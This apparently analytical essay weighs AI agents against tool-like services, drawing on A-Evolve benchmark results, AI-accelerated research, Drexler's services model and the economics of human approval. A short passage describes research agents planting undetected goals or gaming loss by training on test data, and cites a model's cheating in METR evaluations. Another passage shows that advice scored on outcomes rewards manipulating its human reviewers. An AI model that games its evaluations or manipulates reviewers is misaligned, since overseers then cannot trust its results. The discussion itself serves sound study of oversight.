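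The learning also involves very little agency, because an organism only has to try settings at random and recognise success. Houghton's simulation had no learning. Organisms form random groups of four, and a group does well if, for each of the 20 traits, at least one member has the right gene. The average number of right genes climbed quickly to 16. Both simulations helped evolution by letting organisms benefit from having part of the solution. Hinton and Nowlan add that learning matters much less to evolution where partial solutions are already useful.

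### An agent that repairs a deployed system

A language model's surroundings keep changing after its training ends. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* that the process of keeping the model up to date "has to be agentic". In agentic evolution, an agent replaces a fixed update rule. It diagnoses the deployed system's failures and decides what to change. Their framework, A-Evolve, mainly changes the model's scaffold, which includes stored programs, instructions and tests.

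Their example is a system that calculates from a company's logs how quickly its online services respond. One day a software update renames a field in the logs, and the calculation starts to fail. One fixed rule would retrain the model on recent failures, which is expensive and can damage unrelated abilities. Another would save a record of each failure and leave the model to work out the new name again every time. A-Evolve goes through these steps:

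1. **Diagnose.** The agent compares failures from several tasks, sets aside errors that look like passing glitches, and finds that the program that reads the logs still expects the old name.
2. **Plan.** It decides what to change and in what order, such as the stored description of the log format, then the program, then the tests.
3. **Update.** It writes the new description, code and tests.
4. **Verify.** The system runs the tests to check that the repair works and breaks nothing else.
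5. **Commit or reject.** The change becomes permanent only if it passes.

Let $s$ be the current system and $d$ the proposed change. The next version is then

$$s_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} s + d & \text{if } d \text{ passes verification} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Natural evolution also keeps some changes and discards others, but it has no equivalent of the first two steps. A-Evolve's agent chooses a change because it expects the change to help, while in natural evolution changes arise without any such prediction and selection acts on them afterwards.

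A stored repair saves work every time the same problem returns. In one test, a system had to reply to a message with film recommendations from a note. It took 29 steps with workflows saved from earlier tasks and 8 steps with the agent's repairs. Suppose the agent had used 400 steps to write and check those repairs. At 21 steps saved per task, the repairs would save more steps than they took after 20 similar tasks. If a problem came up only twice, letting the model work out the answer both times would take fewer steps.

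### The AppWorld test

Lin and colleagues tested A-Evolve on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps for things like email, shopping and payments. Each method learned from 50 tasks and then faced 50 new ones. Automatic prompt search proposes different instructions for the model and keeps those that score best. The stored-workflow method saves reusable procedures from earlier attempts. The table gives the percentage of new tasks that each model completed:

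| Model doing the tasks | Unaided | Prompt search | Stored workflows | A-Evolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 30 | 46 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 | 44 | 50 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 52 | 52 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 82 | 84 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86 | 80 | 88 | 90 |

With 50 tasks, each task is worth two points. Sonnet 4.5 completed one more task with A-Evolve than with stored workflows, but its average share of checks passed per task was slightly lower (96.5% against 97.3%). Haiku completed nine more tasks with A-Evolve, a substantial difference, but the margin of error on each of its two scores is about 13 points either way. Gemini 3 Flash completed 15 more, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

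Sonnet 4.5 wrote the updates in all these tests. Without the updates, it completed 86% of the tasks and Haiku completed 32%, so much of Haiku's improvement may come from using notes and programs written by a stronger model. With its own updates, Sonnet 4.5 completed only two more tasks, though there were just seven it hadn't already completed.

Lin and colleagues also removed parts of the loop one at a time. Every part helped, and removing verification hurt most. Without it, the agent saved two broken programs, and the solver wasted steps whenever it tried to use them. Without planning, the agent produced no working programs at all, because it tried to write instructions for tools that didn't exist yet.

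Verification is also the part that needs the least agency. In the tested version, ordinary software can do all of it: checking that code is valid, that files have the right format and that programs run safely in isolation. The most valuable part of the loop was thus a form of selection. But selection can only accept or reject the changes it is given, and the agent's advantage was in proposing good ones. For example, the agent searched its records, found that login errors had occurred in 18 of 20 training tasks, and prioritized fixing them.

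A good verifier is also hard to build. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing code changes that recent AI agents wrote for a standard benchmark. An agent that learns only from automatic tests could therefore keep many changes that maintainers would reject.

### Whether more computation keeps helping

Lin and colleagues go further and propose that a system's ability to adapt grows with the computation spent on updating it. Let $P^*(C)$ be the best performance that any update method can reach with a computing budget of $C$. Their hypothesis is

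$$C_1 < C_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P^*(C_1) < P^*(C_2)$$

A weaker version, with $\le$ on the right, follows from the definition, because a larger budget allows every method that a smaller one does. Gwern's proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool uses the same reasoning. The strict version is an empirical claim, and it is false for any test on which a system can already get a perfect score.

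In the experiment, Haiku's score rose steadily as the agent went from one round of updates to twelve, while the stored-workflow method soon levelled off. But each round also gave the agent ten more attempts to learn from, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from computation and how much from experience.

The hypothesis also covers every update method, agentic or not. Showing that updating *has to* be agentic would require a proof that agents can reach a level that fixed rules can't, which Lin and colleagues list as future work. For now, the claim rests on a comparison with two fixed methods, neither of which searched over programs and tests as the agent did.

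### Which models write good updates and which benefit

A higher score after an update could mean that the update was good or that the model was good at using it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated these effects by pairing different updaters with different task-solvers. They used seven language models and three tests, covering software repair, online tool use, and tasks that call for written procedures.

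Strong models were no better at writing updates than weak ones. On each test, the best and worst updaters differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, wrote the most helpful updates on the written-procedures test. Its updates raised scores by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, the solver had been failing to filter a set of records. Both models wrote a procedure with essentially the same steps, and either procedure raised the solver's score from 0.67 to 1.

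This conflicts with the first study, in which stronger updaters did better. One possible reason is that the first study required updaters to write working programs as well as advice. As an updater in that study, Haiku got only one tool past verification, and eight of its attempts failed. The follow-up kept the solvers' tool interfaces fixed and had updaters revise procedures, prompts and memories. A weak model may be able to describe a good procedure but unable to write reliable code for it.

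How much a solver gained from updates varied more:

| Model doing the software repairs | Before updates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

Mid-strength models gained the most on this test. The strongest had less room to improve, and the weakest often failed to use the help. On the written-procedures test, Qwen3-32B opened a stored procedure in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6, and it followed the procedures it opened only 14% of the time. The pattern of gains is less consistent on other tests. On the written-procedures test, for example, Qwen3-235B gained only 1.1 points and Haiku gained 15.1. Each gain is the best of three results with different updaters, which makes small gains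 look larger than they are.

Lin and colleagues advise developers to spend their money on the model that does the tasks rather than the one that writes the updates. If they are right, the model that does the tasks must already have most of the capability, and a modest agent is enough to keep it up to date. The follow-up didn't compare the language models with a fixed update rule, so it doesn't show that the updater needs to be an agent.

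### A language model inside a fixed loop

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, combines a capable language model with a process close to ordinary evolution. It keeps a collection of programs and their scores. A fixed procedure picks some of them and prompts the model for changes, an automatic evaluator scores the new programs, and the best ones join the collection as starting points for later rounds. The language model replaces random mutation. If one in a million random edits improves a program, and one in a hundred of the model's edits does, the same loop needs about a ten-thousandth as many attempts to find an improvement when it uses the model.

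AlphaEvolve's loop has little agency, since no part of it has to diagnose a pattern of failures, decide whether an update is worthwhile or keep a plan from one round to the next. According to Genewein and colleagues, its results still include faster methods of matrix multiplication and improvements to production chip circuits. Google DeepMind reports that it also sped up an important piece of the software that trains Gemini, the family of predictive models it runs on, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

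Lin and colleagues object that fixed search procedures can't diagnose why a system fails or coordinate several changes. Their AppWorld results partly support this, since Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 did worse with prompt search than with no updates. But prompt search changes only the wording of instructions. A loop that rewrites code, as AlphaEvolve does, might well have repaired the program that read the logs if someone had specified which program to work on and how to score it.

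A fixed loop therefore depends on people to choose the problem and supply the evaluator. This takes little work for matrix multiplication, where a computer can check and count the steps. It takes much more for a deployed system that fails in new ways every week, so an agent that diagnoses failures should have its biggest advantage there.

### AI agents in AI research

Improving a scaffold does not change the model. If AI could also speed up the research behind new models, agents might be the most efficient route even to a system that only predicts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that prediction is central to AI progress, and that most other methods harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

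Pachocki's post included the loss, a measure of prediction error, of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models released since 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

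The change coincides with heavy use of AI in research, but AI may not be the cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

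Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on the later RL stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from RL. Conversely, OpenAI's loss has broken its earlier trend while two broader capability indexes have not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output.

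METR has more direct evidence from Anthropic, where it investigated how much the company's own AI systems were speeding up its research. According to the summary of METR's report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling of this kind, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the published version of the report that the company has already crossed it.

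The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts this explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. At that time, AI agents weren't yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, by a similar amount, Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from large-scale RL on reasoning, a year later.

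In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Such reports can differ partly because the amount of code written can grow faster than the pace of progress. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. The company may gain less, since researchers also wait for experiments. If a third of research time goes on training runs that AI can't shorten, doing everything else instantly would only triple the speed.

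### If agents are the quickest way to build a predictor

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes how the speed-up could reinforce itself, with better models doing more research, which leads to better models. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each step adds to the next. Suppose capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, there would be no limit to the number of doublings within 24 months. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow any real process long before that, but consider it unknown at what point.

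Davidson thinks a doubling of speed from AI labour shows that large gains are possible despite a shortage of computing power. The shortage could still limit later gains. Some improvements are also hard to discover in small experiments. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in small runs and 4 times as efficient in runs 100,000 times as large. He expects such techniques to weaken the feedback only slightly. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, largely through many minor changes. Agents and fixed loops can both make changes of this kind.

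If agents turn out to build predictors fastest, the claim that agency is more efficient would hold for the research process, but the resulting predictor could still have no goals. For example, an agent can write, test and improve the training program for a system that answers questions about drugs. The system's answers need not depend on who wrote that program, and the developer can switch the agent off when training ends.

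The developer would still have to trust the agent during the research. An agent that selects training data or edits the training program could introduce an error, or a goal, that no test detects. It might also lower the measured loss without improving the predictor, for instance by including test data in the training set. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's evaluations shows that this is a practical concern.

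A-Evolve learns from what happens after release, which Scientist AI's design rules out for its Predictor. This poses little risk for a program that reads logs, but an agent that maintained a public forecaster of bank runs could end up favouring forecasts that cause runs if it kept the updates after which the forecaster's predictions came true most often.

Competition pressures companies to use agents. If agents double the speed of research, a company that refuses to use them needs two years to do what its rivals do in one, even if both want to build the same goal-free predictor. Kaplan argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which would still allow agents whose work people check.

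However, it isn't clear how much of the measured speed-up depends on agency. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers everything AI contributes to research, from agents that run experiments overnight to models that write a single function on request. Researchers also work faster when they ask for one piece of code at a time, read it and decide what to do next, and none of the published figures separate this gain from the gain due to agents.

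## Separate services and human approval in place of one agent

Developers could also automate research, and much else, without putting any single agent in charge. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes how a growing collection of AI services could together have general intelligence. No single system would need to be able to do everything or pursue long-term goals.

Shah (2019), in a summary of Drexler's report, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system with superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology would still turn one text into another and stop. Training that rewards both quality and efficiency would discourage it from using computation for anything else.

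The collection becomes general because one of its services develops new ones. Suppose the drug chemists need forecasts of kidney damage and no existing system provides them. A development service gathers the data, trains a model, tests it and hands it over. The new model forecasts kidney damage but cannot build or change AI systems. Drexler expects AI research to become a set of such services, so that AI technology could keep improving without any system rewriting itself.

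### Dividing up a drug project

Drexler applies the model to biomedical research in reply to a warning by Nate Soares. Soares had suggested that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that medical research consists of many different tasks, and that developers would have little reason to train one system on all of them as a single task. The drug project might divide like this:

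| Who does it | Task | When the task ends |
|---|---|---|
| Design services | Propose molecules that fit a written specification | They deliver a list |
| Prediction services | Estimate binding and toxicity | They report the probabilities |
| Critics | Look for faults in the proposals | They submit their objections |
| Laboratory service | Runs the approved experiments | It returns the results or reaches its budget |
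| Chemists and managers | Choose the disease, the budget and the plan | They decide to stop |
| Regulators, doctors and patients | Decide on trials and treatment | They give or refuse permission |

Some of these services are agents, which Drexler's model allows. The laboratory service, for example, has to work around a broken robot. But its goal ends with the assignment, so it has no use for money or computers afterwards. Only the people have the goal of getting a drug to patients.

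People who rely on AI advice could still lose control if the advice manipulates them. Drexler's remedy is to change how developers score it. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that the chemists follow advice $x$, and $V(x)$ the value of the result if they do, counting the result as zero if they don't. The two possible scores are

$$q(x)\,V(x) \quad \text{(results)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad V(x) \quad \text{(results if followed)}$$

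Suppose a plan is worth 10 and the chemists have a 50% chance of accepting an honest description of it. An exaggerated description raises the chance to 90%. The exaggeration raises the first score from 5 to 9 but leaves the second at 10, so only the first score rewards it. Drexler warns that competition may undo the second score's advantage, because customers may prefer whichever adviser is most persuasive.

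### Whether one agent would outperform the services

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler, doubts that it can compete. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent.

He argues that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services for understanding and writing would share that impression. People also use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If every service needs common sense and a knowledge of physics, it may be more efficient to build one system that has both and learns new tasks quickly.

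Shah adds that in deep learning, systems trained as a whole have repeatedly done better than systems people assembled from designed parts. He expects services to come first and more integrated systems to replace them gradually as computing power and data grow. In emails that Shah published with the summary, Drexler replied that the advantage of a unified agent is an illusion. An agent that designs drugs must still interpret requests, generate candidates, test them and plan experiments, so putting these functions inside one system hides the work without removing it.

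This addresses the claim that one agent would be simpler, but not Shah's point about training. Parts that learn together can develop ways of exchanging information that no engineer would have designed. One reader of Shah's summary suggested a compromise: keep the services separate but pass error signals between them during training. Shah thought this could work, but that people would find the messages between the services increasingly hard to understand.

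Language models have since settled part of the dispute. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett (2023) criticises the report for overlooking foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler (2023) accepts that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services. He also concedes that a single model with many abilities significantly weakens his argument that unified agents would be more complex, and that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought.

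Drexler still sees no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents are more valuable. A general model makes it easier to create specialists, because developers can adapt the same model to translate, summarise or answer medical questions. Ngo was right that sharing abilities across tasks is efficient, but services can share a model without sharing a goal. One copy can propose molecules while another criticises them, and neither needs to remember the other's work. Barnett credits Drexler with expecting millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unit. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits him with foreseeing before ChatGPT that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of services.

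Services that share a model are weaker checks on each other. If two critics each miss 10% of dangerous molecules and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both, but up to 10% can if the critics are copies of one model and tend to miss the same molecules. Drexler proposes giving critics different training, instructions and information, but the benefit depends on how different their mistakes become.

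People can also turn the services into an agent. In the discussion of Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and both to the internet. Drexler accepts in his report that services could be used to build dangerous agents, and he sees no sharp line between services and agents. Ngo expects the danger to come from the service that coordinates the others, since it would need broad knowledge and long plans. In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler divides the coordinating role too. Several systems propose competing plans, people choose among them with AI advice, and other systems carry out parts of the chosen plan within fixed budgets. This could work technically, but it lasts only while people think their involvement is worth the delay.

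### How much approval slows a project

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of that delay. If a job takes $m$ hours of machine work and $h$ hours of human approval, and the machine becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{m+h}{m/k+h} \;<\; \frac{m+h}{h}$$

For nine hours of machine work and one hour of approval, this gives:

| Machine speed | Machine work | Approval | Total | Overall speed-up |
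|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 0.9 hours | 1 hour | 1.9 hours | 5.3 |
| 100 times faster | 0.09 hours | 1 hour | 1.09 hours | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.009 hours | 1 hour | 1.009 hours | 9.9 |

No machine can make the whole job more than ten times faster while approval still takes an hour. A rival that drops approval and uses the machine that is 100 times faster finishes in about five and a half minutes. Dropping approval saved a tenth of the time when the machine took nine hours, but it saves more than nine-tenths with the faster machine. The pressure to drop approval therefore grows as AI improves.

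*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies Amdahl's law to high-speed trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed, a limit few trading firms could accept.

In the drug project, by contrast, if each experiment takes a week of laboratory time and each approval takes an hour, removing approval makes the project only 0.6% faster. Approval delays each job but doesn't necessarily limit how many jobs a company can do, because ten reviewers can approve ten projects at once and the machines can work on other things while they wait. In that case, the main cost is the reviewers' wages.

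Drexler similarly distinguishes tactics from strategy. He expects people to give machines control of missile defence and trading, where fractions of a second matter, but to keep decisions about long-term strategy. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can pick one quickly. People can also approve a rapid response in advance, as governments do with plans for nuclear retaliation. Approving a policy takes less time than approving each action, but it leaves the system to judge when the policy applies.

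Human approval takes time, and it can also make decisions worse. Suppose a reviewer overrides 5 of every 100 choices. A weak system makes 20 mistakes per 100, so if four of the overrides correct a mistake and one spoils a good choice, the mistakes fall to 17. A stronger system makes only one mistake per 100. Even if the reviewer corrects it, the other four overrides spoil good choices, and the mistakes rise to four.

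Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square. Eventually, the work left to people was mostly preparing openings.

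Unlike chess, a drug project has no fixed aim. The chemists may reject an effective molecule because patients would hate the side effects, a concern the system may not have accounted for. Drexler therefore regards oversight as part of finding out what people want. That benefit depends on reviewers paying attention, but a company has a strong incentive to let them approve work without scrutiny. In the ten-hour job, cutting the approval from an hour to six minutes raises the overall speed-up from 9 times to 53 times when the machine works 100 times faster.

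### Why companies might build agents anyway

In the economic half of his essay, Gwern argues that people want results more than advice. An investor would rather have the profit than an excellent tip that expires within microseconds, and a driver would rather arrive than receive directions. He concludes that companies that supply results will tend to beat companies that supply recommendations. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some areas, but he expects the economic pressure to adopt them to continue.

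In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect agentic planners, which are systems that use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They would be useful, since many valuable tasks involve planning and acting. They may also be the easiest systems to build with the available techniques, even for tasks that another design could do. And planning may arise as an unintended by-product of sophistication.

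These reasons support different conclusions. Usefulness explains why customers would buy agents even if tools were just as intelligent. Suppose two drug-research systems had identical knowledge and judgement, but one waited for chemists to approve each order while the other placed orders overnight. The second might win every customer, but its success would not be evidence about whether the first could become superintelligent.

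The argument from available techniques is about efficiency, so it could be true of today's training methods and become false if somebody invents a better way to train tools. Only the by-product argument is about whether intelligence itself tends to produce agency, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence of commercial demand. Gwern also argues that agents think better than tools, which would make tools even less competitive, but the economic pressure toward agents doesn't depend on this.

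Drexler's view that unified agents offer little extra value is most convincing where a company can get the same result from a set of services, and less convincing where the customer is paying to avoid making decisions. Services could meet that demand too if another service made the decisions, but together they would then work much like the agent they were meant to replace.

### Answers that are cheap to check

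Approval takes little work when an answer is much easier to check than to find. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line a second without a break would need about 197 days to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

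Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement of such a proof means the same as the original conjecture and that the proof uses no improper assumptions. But nobody has to follow the argument or trust the system that found it, because a false step fails the formal check whatever its cause. This is the best case for a superintelligent tool, because it could produce proofs far beyond human ability and approving them would take people hardly any more work.

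In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI to increasingly write software along with a proof that it works. The proof only shows that the program meets its specification, so people still have to specify what they want. Ordinary software tests leave more room for error. METR reported in its notes that project maintainers would reject many of the AI-written changes that pass such tests.

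Other answers are hard to check however well the system explains them. Nobody can prove from a molecule's structure that it will be safe for patients to take for ten years. A trial can provide evidence, but it is slow, and people have to accept some risk before it begins. For a merger or a military strategy, there may be no second attempt. Wrong answers do the most harm in these decisions, and a reviewer who can't check the answer has to rely on trust.

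Easy checking helps agents as well as tools. Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* describes coding agents that, without involving the user, direct a model to write a program, test whether it works and try again if it doesn't. An automatic test that saves a reviewer an hour can also make the reviewer seem unnecessary. Whether a person stays involved then depends on what the test doesn't check.

### How much people still steer

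People still guided a lot of AI work in 2026, even in software. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, though AI wrote most of the production code. This figure doesn't show how much approval slowed the work, because it may count a person who writes one sentence of instructions the same as a person who rewrites half the code.

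Human involvement can also shrink during a single project. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A mathematician whom the system has outpaced can still rely on a proof checker, but a drug project has no equivalent.

Neither case shows that human steering is permanent. People may steer because the systems still need help, because the company wants control, or because it hasn't yet reorganised its work. If the systems need help, the steering will probably decline as they improve. A company that wants control could keep people steering for longer, but this would slow its work more as its machines got faster.

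### Limiting autonomy by law

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, doesn't rely on companies to accept that disadvantage voluntarily. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes that society build powerful AI tools but avoid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car can be highly autonomous because its task is narrow. A system that answers questions about all of science can be general and highly intelligent if people decide what to do with the answers. His proposals include limits on computing power and stricter legal liability for systems that combine all three.

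This would permit the question-answering drug system and a laboratory robot that works unattended on one kind of experiment. It would restrict a general superintelligence that ran the whole project and could take on any other. Aguirre's plan needs governments to act because he assumes that companies will otherwise want the combination. If Drexler is right that services can provide nearly all the same benefits, society would lose little from such a law. If Gwern is right, society would lose more, and companies would have a stronger reason to evade the law.

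The law would also have to cover how people use a system after its release. A general, intelligent tool may have little autonomy when a company sells it, but a customer can add a scaffold that lets it act in a loop. Similarly, each of Drexler's services might pass a test for narrowness or limited autonomy, even if the services were general, intelligent and autonomous together once another service coordinated them. Regulators would therefore have to judge the whole arrangement, including whether the people who approve its decisions have enough time and knowledge to refuse.
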